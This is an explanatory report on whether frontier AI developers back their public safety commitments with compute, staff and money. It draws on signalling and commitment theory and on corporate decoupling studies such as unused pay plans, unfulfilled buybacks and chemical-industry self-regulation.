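# Do AI developers back their safety commitments with compute, staff and money?

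## What are safety commitments, and which resources could back them?

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will keep their models from doing serious harm. A company may promise to test each model for dangerous abilities, to hold back a model it cannot make safe, or to spend a certain amount on research into the risks. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company keeps these promises, because the work happens inside the company.

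That work takes computing capacity, staff and money, and the company usually has other uses for all of them. So one way to judge how seriously a developer takes its published commitments is to check whether they change how it allocates those resources.

The safety commitments in this report come from frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and spending, covers the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Definitions of the frontier vary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary promises in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA. That document defines frontier AI as general-purpose models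 that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

California's SB 53, a state law of September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Fixed thresholds may become outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the EU's code of practice on severe AI risks, intended it for 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

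A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual parts. The developer picks a danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, and defines a threshold, the level of ability at which a model without extra protection would pose an unacceptable risk. It tests its models against that threshold before and during training, perhaps each time their capabilities have grown by some multiple, and again before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer may have to secure the model's files against theft and limit what users can get the model to do. If it has no effective protections, it should restrict further development and release until it does.

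By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the measures in these documents are voluntary, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and carry it out (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). According to the international report, the field also lacks clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable or which protection a given capability calls for. A developer can therefore follow its framework exactly and still have considerable freedom in where it sets the threshold.

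### Three kinds of promise

Published commitments vary in how strictly they bind a company. A resource pledge is a promise to give a stated amount or share of compute, staff or money to safety. For example, a company might promise to use one in ten of its research chips for safety work for the next two years. Someone with access to the company's records could calculate whether it kept that promise, once everyone agreed on what counts as safety work.

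A conditional commitment is a promise to stop, delay or add protection if a stated condition is met. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can plan an attack on a power grid until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. This promise doesn't specify a sum of money. Most of the cost comes only if the condition is met, and it may then be large, because a finished model earns nothing until it is released. There is also a smaller, earlier cost, because someone has to run tests, on chips the company could use for other things, to find out whether the condition has been met.

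Then there is the general statement of priority: "Safety comes first in everything we build." This is compatible with any budget whatsoever.

A single document can mix all of these, and readers tend to remember the strongest sentence. The companies at Seoul promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This is a conditional commitment that could be enormously expensive to keep. In the same text, they promised to assign "sufficient resources" to the work. They did not specify how much is sufficient, so in practice this is only a statement of priority.

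### Compute

Compute is the computing capacity developers use to train, study and run AI models. It is often measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Because chips differ in performance, Epoch AI converts each type into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips before adding them up.

A frontier developer divides its chip-hours among several uses. In capability research, its staff train stronger models and try out better methods. In safety research, they try to make models less dangerous or better understood, for instance by looking inside a model for signs that it is deceiving its testers. Together, these make up R&D compute. Much of the rest goes to running models for paying customers, who use them to answer questions or write code.

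Safeguards are the monitoring, filters and security measures that run alongside the model. A filter that checks every conversation uses more computing power as traffic grows, and keeps using it for as long as the product runs. A research result, by contrast, can stay useful without further computing. Finally, some chips sit idle. Epoch AI counts the chips available to each developer but does not estimate how many are in use.

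These uses compete because they run on much the same hardware. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) quotes a developer's financial filing in which the company calls its chips "a single, fungible pool", shared among paying customers, its own staff, and the research and development of new models. According to the filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded supply, and the company buys most of its capacity under multi-year contracts signed well in advance. The pool is therefore roughly fixed over a few months, so time spent on safety research is unavailable for earning revenue or developing the next model.

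Gan's model can be used to estimate how long a developer would be delayed if it gave capability research less of its compute. Suppose that research speed rises with the square root of the compute used, that total compute doubles every six months, and that the developer is on course to reach some level of capability in 18 months. If it halves the share of compute that goes to capability research, that research runs at 1/√2, or about 71%, of the speed it would otherwise have had at any given time. The developer would finish 7.5 months late with a fixed stock of chips, but 4.1 months late with the growing stock assumed here. These results depend on assumed numbers, and a real developer's delay could be longer or shorter. But the developer would still be slowed, and a company in a close race might consider four months a serious delay.

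Cloud companies run some developers' models on their own machines and sell access to them, and Epoch AI points out that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. A company also gives up almost nothing if it lets its safety researchers use chips that would otherwise sit idle overnight, although those chip-hours look the same in a report as hours that other teams wanted.

Research hours can also be hard to classify. Gan considers safety research difficult to tell apart from capability research, partly because legitimate safety work can make a model more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably should prevent some accidents, and it also appeals to customers.

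Even an accurate count of safety compute would miss part of a developer's safety effort. Anthropic proposed compute allocation as a public measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research does not usually need as much compute as training a frontier model, so its share of compute does not represent the whole safety effort. Any developer with a low share could use this argument to defend it, which is a good reason to look at staff and money as well.

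### Staff and money

Companies that sign the EU code promise that their management will oversee the allocation of human, financial and computational resources, along with access to information, to the people responsible for severe risks. The amounts must be "appropriate", but the code does not specify them.

Staff are the easiest resource to count. A headcount shows how many people a company has assigned to teams with safety in their name, which is useful to know because skilled researchers are scarce. It does not show how senior those people are, how much compute they may use, or whether anyone has to listen when they object to a launch. The EU code also mentions access to information, which matters because fifty safety researchers who cannot examine the newest model can do less than their number suggests. A headcount can also understate the effort, since engineers on product teams may spend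 part of their week on safeguards. And as AI systems take over more of the research, some of the effort shifts from staff to compute.

Money puts salaries and chips in the same unit, but company accounts rarely divide it in a useful way. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI companies, two of them from the detailed documents they had to publish when they listed on the stock market. Its categories are R&D compute, compute for serving customers, staff, and everything else, with no separate category for safety. R&D compute includes chip-hours used to look for deception in a model as well as those used to make the model better at selling things.

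Staff spending figures also need careful interpretation. Epoch AI's totals include pay in company shares, which costs shareholders but takes no cash out of the budget, and for one of the three companies it could not separate staff from other spending. There is also a risk of double counting, because a developer that announces a share of its compute for safety, and then a sum of money for safety, may be describing the same rented chips.

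### Shares and what they are shares of

Developers often prefer to express the resources they devote to safety as percentages. A developer can change such a percentage substantially, without reallocating any resources, by choosing what to count as safety work or which total to divide by.

Gan's paper assumes a starting allocation of 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research therefore gets 5% of total compute, but about 9% of R&D compute (5 of 55 points). The table adds two invented details to this example: 5 of the 45 points for customers run safeguards, and cloud partners run the developer's models on additional chips equal to a fifth of the developer's own.

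| Counted as safety | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (5) | The developer's total compute (100) | 5% |
| Safety research (5) | R&D compute (55) | 9.1% |
| Safety research and safeguards (10) | The developer's total compute (100) | 10% |
| Safety research (5) | Total compute including partners' chips (120) | 4.2% |

All of these figures are correct. The last row reflects a difficulty, since Epoch AI says that how it counts chips held by partners may shift its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the difficulty is separating the AI developer from the parent company. Epoch AI tries to exclude the chips used to recommend advertisements, but acknowledges that the division is not always clear.

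A company that promises "10% of our compute" could mean 10% of its total compute as that total grows, or a fixed amount equal to 10% of what it has today. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows sixteenfold in two years, and the fixed amount would then be about 0.6% of the total.

### A test for promises

If a developer means a promise, it should make some decision about compute, staff or money differently because of it. A developer that did not mean the promise would be less willing to give up those resources.

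For a resource pledge, this means safety researchers get chips, colleagues or funds that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. For a conditional commitment, it means the company pays for model testing beforehand and, if a model crosses the threshold, delays a launch or buys protection it would otherwise have gone without. A general statement of priority is hard to assess this way because it doesn't specify which decision should change.

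The words "because of it" set the hardest requirement to meet. A developer that would have spent a tenth of its research compute on safety anyway, perhaps because the work also improves its products, can pledge a tenth and keep the pledge without changing anything. The safety research is still worth having, but the pledge did not cause it. Spending can also understate a developer's commitment. A developer may fully intend to keep a conditional commitment but never build a model that crosses the threshold, in which case its accounts would show only the cost of the tests.

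## Why would spending reveal more than words?

Spending shows whether a developer means its promise only if a developer that doesn't mean it would be less willing to spend on it. Economists have studied when this holds since the 1970s, mostly in other settings such as hiring, where an applicant knows her own ability but the employer has to guess. An AI developer is in a similar position to the applicant. Its leaders know how much they care about safety, while customers, regulators and prospective staff have to infer it from what the company says and does.

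### When words are enough

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing and doesn't oblige the sender to do anything. "Safety comes first in everything we build" is cheap talk. Such messages can still be informative when the sender has no reason to lie. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a job applicant and an employer with two vacancies, one demanding and one easy. If the applicant wants the demanding job only if she is able to do it well, and otherwise prefers the easy one, she has no reason to lie about her ability. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it either way, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

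*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes. In its model, a sender knows a number and wants the receiver to believe a somewhat different one. The receiver can't trust an exact figure, because every sender would distort it. The paper proves that the sender can still credibly reveal which of several ranges the number falls in, and that messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixes errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

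For example, suppose the weight a developer gives to safety is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and each developer wants to seem 0.1 more careful than it is. In the standard version of the model, developers can credibly send at most two messages, "low" for values below 0.3 and "high" for values above. Listeners take these to mean 0.15 and 0.65 on average. A developer at 0.2 would like to pass for 0.3, but 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, so it truthfully says "low". If developers want to seem 0.25 or more above their true value, no message is credible.

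Public talk about safety often resembles Sally's second case. Careless and careful developers alike would like customers, staff and regulators to think them careful. Cheap talk can't inform anyone when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Private conversations may be more informative. A developer and a government tester who both want to prevent an accident have good reason to be frank with each other about a dangerous model.

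Real people also lie less than these models predict, as Farrell and Rabin acknowledge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model, and the resulting model falls between cheap talk and costly signals. A developer might face such a cost if its own engineers would object to a false claim. That would make its statements somewhat more credible, but outsiders would have to know how strongly the engineers would object.

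### When a signal has to be costly

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what employers could rely on instead of words when applicants have reason to exaggerate. His main example was education, which he assumed, for the sake of argument, teaches nothing useful. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less able applicants 1 and the more able ones 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, a more able applicant spends 0.75 to gain 1, while a less able applicant would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Only the more able applicants therefore get the education, so the employer can tell the two groups apart, and experience will confirm the employer's belief that education indicates ability.

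A costly signal is an act that informs observers because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. Expense alone isn't enough. Spence points out that if education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being believed is worth 10 to a developer, and that each percentage point of resources it gives to safety has a net cost of 0.5 for a sincere developer and 1.5 for an insincere one. Both pay the same price for chips, but the sincere developer's net cost is lower because it wants the research. The table assumes that observers believe any developer that gives the stated amount.

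| Points given to safety | Sincere developer's net gain | Insincere developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| 25 | 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 | 10 − 37.5 = −27.5 |

An insincere developer breaks even at a pledge of 10/1.5, or about 6.7 points, and a sincere one at 10/0.5, or 20 points. A pledge between 6.7 and 20 points therefore indicates sincerity, because only a sincere developer would gain from making and delivering it. An insincere developer would still gain from delivering a 5-point pledge, so observers who understood this would stop treating 5 points as a sign of sincerity.

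Separation also depends on which pledges are available. In Spence's example, if applicants could get only one unit of education or three, one would be so easy to get that it distinguished nobody, and three so hard that nobody wanted them. Developers would have the same problem if they could pledge only 5 points or 25.

The biggest weakness of the developer example is the assumption that only sincerity lowers the cost. If idle chips or benefits to its products cut an insincere developer's cost to 0.6 a point, it could give 10 points, pay 6 and gain 4. The spending shows only that safety work costs this developer little, and observers still have to work out why. Spence noticed a related problem with education, which may stop working as a signal if it is so productive relative to its cost that everyone invests heavily in it.

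In his model, asking for more education than necessary is also pure waste, since it doesn't improve the sorting. Observers would likewise learn nothing more about a developer's sincerity if it raised its pledge from 7 points to 19, and the increase would cost a sincere developer another 6. But the extra points would pay for safety research, which may be worth having for its own sake.

### Adding the chance of getting caught

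So far we have assumed that every developer that pledges 10 points gives 10 points, but a developer can announce a pledge and then not deliver it. If nobody could find out, the announcement would again reveal no more than words, whatever number it contained.

Suppose instead that outsiders catch a broken pledge with probability p, and that the developer then loses L in total through fines, departing staff and other consequences. A developer that pledges with no intention of delivering gains 10 from being believed and expects to lose pL, so it comes out ahead on average when pL is less than 10. If L is 30, it breaks even when p is one in three. At p = 0.2, its expected loss is 6 and it gains 4 on average. At p = 0.5, its expected loss is 15 and it loses 5 on average.

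The size of the pledge doesn't appear in this calculation. A developer that plans to give nothing can promise 50 points as easily as 5, so a large pledge is no evidence of sincerity unless someone can check delivery. (Whether outsiders can do this is covered in a later section.) Checking also does little if nobody cares about the result. If the penalty for getting caught is only 8, the developer gains by defaulting even when detection is certain.

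Better detection can also make an insincere developer keep its pledge. With p = 0.5, such a developer would lose 5 on average by defaulting on a 5-point pledge but gain 2.5 by delivering, so it will deliver, and safety researchers will get their chips. Observers will learn something useful, that the developer responds to penalties, but they will learn little about why it made the pledge.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

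A developer may make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. Economists usually call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best plan to follow when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977) analysed it for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion*.

One of their examples is a flood plain where a government would prefer nobody to live. The government could announce that it will never build dams there, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, it will be sensible to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same issue. Once an invention exists, society would do best to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

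In both examples, when the government decides in the second period, it treats what people did in the first as fixed. It ignores how their expectations of its decision shaped those actions. Kydland and Prescott stressed that this can happen to policymakers who are not "stupid or evil", and even when everyone agrees on the goal.

A company can get most of the benefit of a safety pledge before it has fully kept it. Researchers join the company because of the pledge, and regulators may hold off on regulating it. By the second year, the company already has most of these benefits, so it has an incentive to give its product teams the chips it promised to safety research.

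In the numerical example, a sincere developer's 10-point pledge costs 5 to deliver. Once the developer has benefited from being believed, it compares that cost with the expected penalty for defaulting. With p = 0.2, the expected penalty is 6, so it delivers. If a rival then releases a much stronger model and the cost of each point rises from 0.5 to 0.8, delivery costs 8 and the developer defaults, even though its leaders were sincere when they made the pledge. With p = 0.5, the expected penalty would be 15, and the developer would still deliver.

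Observers who foresee this will discount the pledge. That hurts a sincere developer most, because it wants them to believe it and can't convince them. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggested, for instance, that new fiscal and monetary rules take effect only after two years. The same delay would stop a developer from cutting its safety budget as soon as a rival launched a product.

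### Tying hands and sinking costs

The economist Thomas Schelling had already considered how to escape this problem. In the 1950s, the United States needed other countries to believe it would fight to defend distant allies, even though it might prefer not to when the moment came. As the political scientist Reiter explains, Schelling's answer was that a state can tie its hands, making it impossible or extremely damaging to go back on its word. It can sign a binding alliance treaty or station a small force abroad. The force may be too small to stop an invasion, but a government whose soldiers have been attacked will find it hard to stay out of the war.

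An arrangement like this is a commitment device, which penalizes the promiser for breaking the promise later or makes breaking it impossible. Having fewer options can benefit the promiser because other people act on the promise.

Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business. Suppose a manufacturer would have to build specialised equipment to serve one customer, and fears that the customer will cancel. The customer can offer a "hostage", something valuable that it forfeits if it cancels. A customer that expects to cancel will be reluctant to offer one, so the hostage helps the manufacturer choose whom to deal with. It also gives the customer a reason to stay. Williamson warned that the manufacturer might find an excuse to keep the hostage. The best hostage is therefore something the customer values highly but the manufacturer has little use for. An AI developer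 that agreed to forfeit money to a rival if it broke a safety pledge would give that rival a strong incentive to allege a breach.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. A leader who publicly threatens war ties their hands, because voters will punish them for backing down. A leader who mobilises troops sinks costs, because the money is spent whatever happens next. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that leaders nonetheless seem to bluff in practice.

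Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilisation both costs money whatever happens and raises the chance of winning a war. In his model, bluffing becomes possible. An outsider should therefore be careful about treating an expensive act as proof of intent, particularly if it brings other benefits. For example, a developer that builds a large computing cluster for safety research could later use it to train its next product.

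### What kind of signal is a resource pledge?

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's tied hands and sunk costs by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds to AI. It classes public commitments to test models as tied hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Its examples of installment costs include accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres. Its examples of reducible costs, which the sender incurs up front but can offset later, include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

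The table applies these categories to resource pledges. The last column shows how credible people in Quek's experiments found each kind of signal, on a scale from 0 to 6, when it cost the sender nothing, a little or a lot.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | A resource pledge of this kind | Credibility at no, low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens later | A non-refundable gift to outside safety researchers | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
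| Reducible cost | Now, but keeping the promise offsets it | A deposit that a trustee returns as safety teams receive their chips | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | Monthly chip-hours for safety teams over two years | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if the sender breaks the promise | A contract with a penalty for any shortfall | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |

Most promises of a share of compute over several years belong in the installment row. Quek distinguishes two versions. In the first, the sender can't escape the future payments, perhaps because dismantling something would cost more than maintaining it. In the second, the sender may stop paying, which brings back the problem of time inconsistency, so the signal may also need some form of tied hands. A developer that promises chip-hours but keeps control of the chips has made the second kind of promise.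 The main thing holding it to that promise is the embarrassment of breaking it publicly, which depends on somebody noticing.

The experiments suggest that ordinary people see this weakness too. In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war, and randomly varied the cost of the signal within each of four experiments. When the cost was high, sunk costs, tied hands and reducible costs all made the threat significantly more credible than a free signal did, but installments had no statistically clear effect. Small costs made a difference only when they were reducible.

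These results concern what people believe about an imaginary country, which may differ from what a regulator should believe about a company. Comparisons within a row are also safer than comparisons between rows. Average credibility at no cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, although a cost of zero should mean the same thing in each, so the wording seems to have mattered a good deal.

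Real pledges often mix the categories. Building a dedicated safety cluster is a sunk cost, running it adds installment costs, and announcing it ties the company's hands a little. How observers interpret a pledge can also change over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applies signalling theory to AI, treats a signal's meaning as emerging from how a community uses it. If several developers announced large pledges and quietly dropped them, observers would trust the next such announcement less, even from a developer that intended to deliver.

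### Do commitment devices change behaviour?

The theory predicts that some people will choose to restrict their own options and will benefit from doing so. Two field experiments in the Philippines tested this with bank customers.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin describe a savings account they designed with a bank. Customers couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and the account paid no extra interest. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random; 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer than in the control group. That average includes everyone who turned the account down, so the effect on those who opened one was probably much larger.

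In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account in which they deposited their own money for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine and its by-products. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. Only 11% of smokers offered the account accepted. Smokers offered the account, including those who declined, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at 12 months. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, it raised the pass rate among those who accepted by about 27 percentage points.

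Both experiments support the idea that binding oneself can work, but they also show that most people decline to do it, even when it might help them. Somebody who refused the smoking contract may have sincerely wanted to quit but doubted that they could, or needed the money. Similarly, a developer that refuses a binding pledge may be sincere, but outsiders have less reason to rely on what it says.

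With both devices, the bank held the customer's money, and in the smoking experiment it returned the money only to customers who passed a laboratory test, so neither device relied on the customer's word. A developer that makes a resource pledge typically holds the chips, records the hours and decides what counts as safety research. The experiments are therefore better evidence for pledges that an outsider enforces than for ordinary pledges. They also studied personal habits, saving and smoking, and a company allocates its resources quite differently.

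### A firm has many decision-makers

The people who make a company's promises may not be the people who have to carry them out. A chief executive can announce that a share of compute will go to safety, while someone else schedules the chips each week and answers to managers whose products are late. The safety team could then get less than it was promised, even if everyone involved is honest. Research on decoupling, the gap between what organizations formally adopt and what they do, suggests that this problem is common.

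It is also harder to say what sincerity means for a firm. Some of its leaders may want the pledge for its own sake, others may want it for recruitment, and a few may hope people forget it. Those leaders can also leave. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration can immediately change what people expect of a government's future policy, and a new chief executive could have the same effect at a company. Even an accurate judgement of the people who made the pledge may be out of date by the time the company has to fulfil it.

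Firms can bind themselves in ways that individuals can't. A board can require its own approval for any cut to the safety budget, and a contract can outlast the managers who signed it. A group inside the company may want such rules because it expects to lose later arguments. A head of safety research who can point to a published compute figure is in a stronger position than one who has to ask for chips as a favour. Kydland and Prescott similarly observe that a majority in power may rationally choose constitutional limits on what it can do, because others will then invest with more confidence.

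A pledge can also attract staff who care whether the company keeps it. The company would then lose more by breaking the pledge (a higher L in the numerical example) than if it had hired mostly people who were indifferent to it.

### Sincerity and credibility

A developer is sincere if it intends to keep its pledge because it wants the safety work done. Its pledge is credible if observers have good reason to expect it to deliver. Sincerity and credibility overlap, but neither guarantees the other. The sincere developer whose costs rose from 5 to 8 defaulted when detection was unlikely, while the insincere developer delivered 5 points because it would have lost more by defaulting.

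An insincere developer may also keep its promises for years to build a reputation. Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely for this to be worthwhile, so they signal their ability through costly education instead. Frontier developers are few and make promises repeatedly, so they have a stronger incentive than job applicants to look reliable. This makes their pledges more credible, but it also makes their motives harder to infer from their spending.

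A resource pledge can work as a signal or as a commitment, two mechanisms that political scientists long confused, according to Martin (2010) in *International Institutions*. A signal reveals what somebody already wants, whereas a commitment changes their incentives. If the aim is to get safety research done, a commitment that works on insincere developers is enough. Motives matter more when deciding whether to trust a developer with choices that nobody can monitor, and a pledge kept under threat of a penalty is weak evidence of those motives.

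The evidence a resource test provides therefore depends on both the size of the pledge and whether the developer delivered. Suppose an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Suppose also that 80% of sincere developers would deliver a 10-point pledge, and 20% of insincere ones would. The probability that the developer is sincere then rises from 50% to 80% if it delivers and falls to 20% if it doesn't.

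More developers of both kinds would deliver on a 5-point pledge, say 90% of the sincere and 75% of the insincere. Delivery would then raise the probability that a developer is sincere only to about 55%, but a default would lower it to 29%. These percentages are invented, but whenever nearly everyone would keep a promise, breaking it reveals much more than keeping it.

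## How often do organizations spend as they say they will?

Frontier developers have made too few resource pledges to calculate how often they keep them, but researchers have followed up hundreds of announced plans at other large companies. In one sample, companies never made any awards under about half of their new pay plans for chief executives. In another, companies bought fewer than half of the shares they had said they might buy.

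Lying explains only part of this. Organizations often adopt a policy for one reason and allocate money for quite different ones.

### Two kinds of gap

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gave the original account of decoupling. Meyer and Rowan asked why organizations have so many formal plans and departments when researchers kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody carried out. They argued that organizations adopt many of these structures because outsiders expect them. A company with a safety department looks responsible and can better defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the department prevents accidents.

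However, the structures outsiders expect may not suit an organization's work. The organization would disrupt the work if it enforced them strictly and lose support if it openly dropped them. So it keeps the formal structure, lets its staff work as they think best, and avoids inspecting the result too closely. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this. They tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because inspecting the work would suggest that they doubted somebody's good faith.

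Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where output is hard to judge. The output of a school or a research unit is much harder to appraise than a factory's goods, which a buyer can inspect. Safety research at an AI developer is surely hard to judge too, because nobody can easily tell how much danger a year of it has removed.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) added a second kind of gap, between what an organization does and the result it claims to seek. A developer that promised 10% of its research compute to safety but delivered 3% would have the first kind, between policy and practice. It would have the second if it delivered the full 10% but the safety team's work made no model less dangerous. Measuring compute would reveal only the first. The second may become more common as outsiders demand more accountability, because organizations then carry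 out and document their policies even when doing so does little for the goal.

### Pay plans that paid nothing

In the 1980s, large investors pressed American companies to tie executives' pay to performance. Many boards responded by adopting long-term incentive plans, which reward the chief executive if the company meets set goals over three to six years. A plan changes nobody's pay until the board grants awards under it, so a board can easily adopt one without following through.

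Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined executive pay plans that 408 large and medium-sized companies adopted between 1985 and 1991. In 52% of cases, the company announced no grants. When companies did make grants, the grants averaged 26% of the executive's total pay, so a plan could matter a great deal if the board used it.

Investors rewarded both groups, and the lack of grants made no visible difference to the share price. Over two days around the announcement, shares rose 1.85% more than expected at companies that made grants and 2.13% more than expected at companies that made none. Both groups were still ahead of expectations about a year later. This is surprising because companies typically announced a plan and any first grants in the same document, so an investor who read it carefully could have noticed that the grants were missing.

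Adopting a plan, even one they didn't use, also made companies less likely to make other changes investors wanted, such as appointing a board chair who wasn't the chief executive. The promise eased some of the pressure that might have led to real reform.

*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), an earlier study by the same researchers, examined which companies leave such plans unused, covering 570 large American companies over two decades. Unused plans were especially common at companies with powerful chief executives and at those that had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans than later ones, which were more likely to adopt a plan for appearance's sake because investors had come to expect it.

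### Share buybacks

Share buybacks allow a finer measurement, because a company can carry out any fraction of its plan. The board authorises the company to buy a certain number of its own shares and announces this, and researchers can later count how many it bought.

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) covers 412 large and medium-sized American companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. In an average year with a plan outstanding, a company bought 9% of the shares still available under it. At that rate, it would have bought about 38% after five years (1 − 0.91⁵). Similarly, companies had bought an average of about 43% of the shares authorised under their earlier plans.

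Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buyback plans. The researchers measured that power using four signs, including how many directors had joined the board after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chaired it. Companies also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies with unfulfilled plans, where they may have learned that failing to carry out a plan had little consequence. Companies that had left pay plans unused in the past also tended to follow through less on buybacks.

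These patterns are statistically clear but mostly small, so most of the variation must have other causes. A one-standard-deviation difference in the chief executive's power went with about 0.4 percentage points less buying a year, against an average of 9. A company linked only to companies that had bought none of their announced shares bought about 2 points less than one linked only to companies that had bought them all.

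A buyback plan is also a weaker promise than it sounds, because it permits purchases without setting a date for them. A company may have good reasons to hold back, such as a price war or an unexpected research project. Investors nevertheless welcomed buyback announcements, though they had reacted badly to them before the mid-1980s, according to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008). The change coincided with new beliefs about good management. In separate research, Westphal and Zajac found no sign that investors trusted new plans less as evidence of unfulfilled ones built up. Signalling theory predicts that observers will stop believing promises that anyone can easily make, but these investors were slow to do so.

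### Promises to clean up

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to AI safety, at least in subject. The American chemical manufacturers' association started it in 1989, after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required certain activities and specialists but left each company to decide how much pollution to cut. Each company assessed its own progress every year, with no outside check. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had expelled nobody for falling short.

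*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using pollution records that American factories must file with the government. The study covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. A company whose plants emitted less than expected therefore scored well even if it worked in a dirty part of the industry.

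Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

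This study measured emissions, which are a result, so it can't distinguish between Bromley and Powell's two gaps. Members may have ignored the codes, or they may have carefully followed the hundred management practices with little effect on toxic releases. Either way, a poor performer could benefit from the programme's good reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each company a reason to leave the effort to others.

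In *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022) compared what the four oil companies said about clean energy from 2009 to 2020 with what they did and where they invested. Pledges outnumbered concrete actions, and the researchers called the spending on clean energy "insignificant and opaque". Scimex's *Oil giants all talk, no climate action* (2022) reported that some of the companies also acted directly against their pledges to reduce oil exploration.

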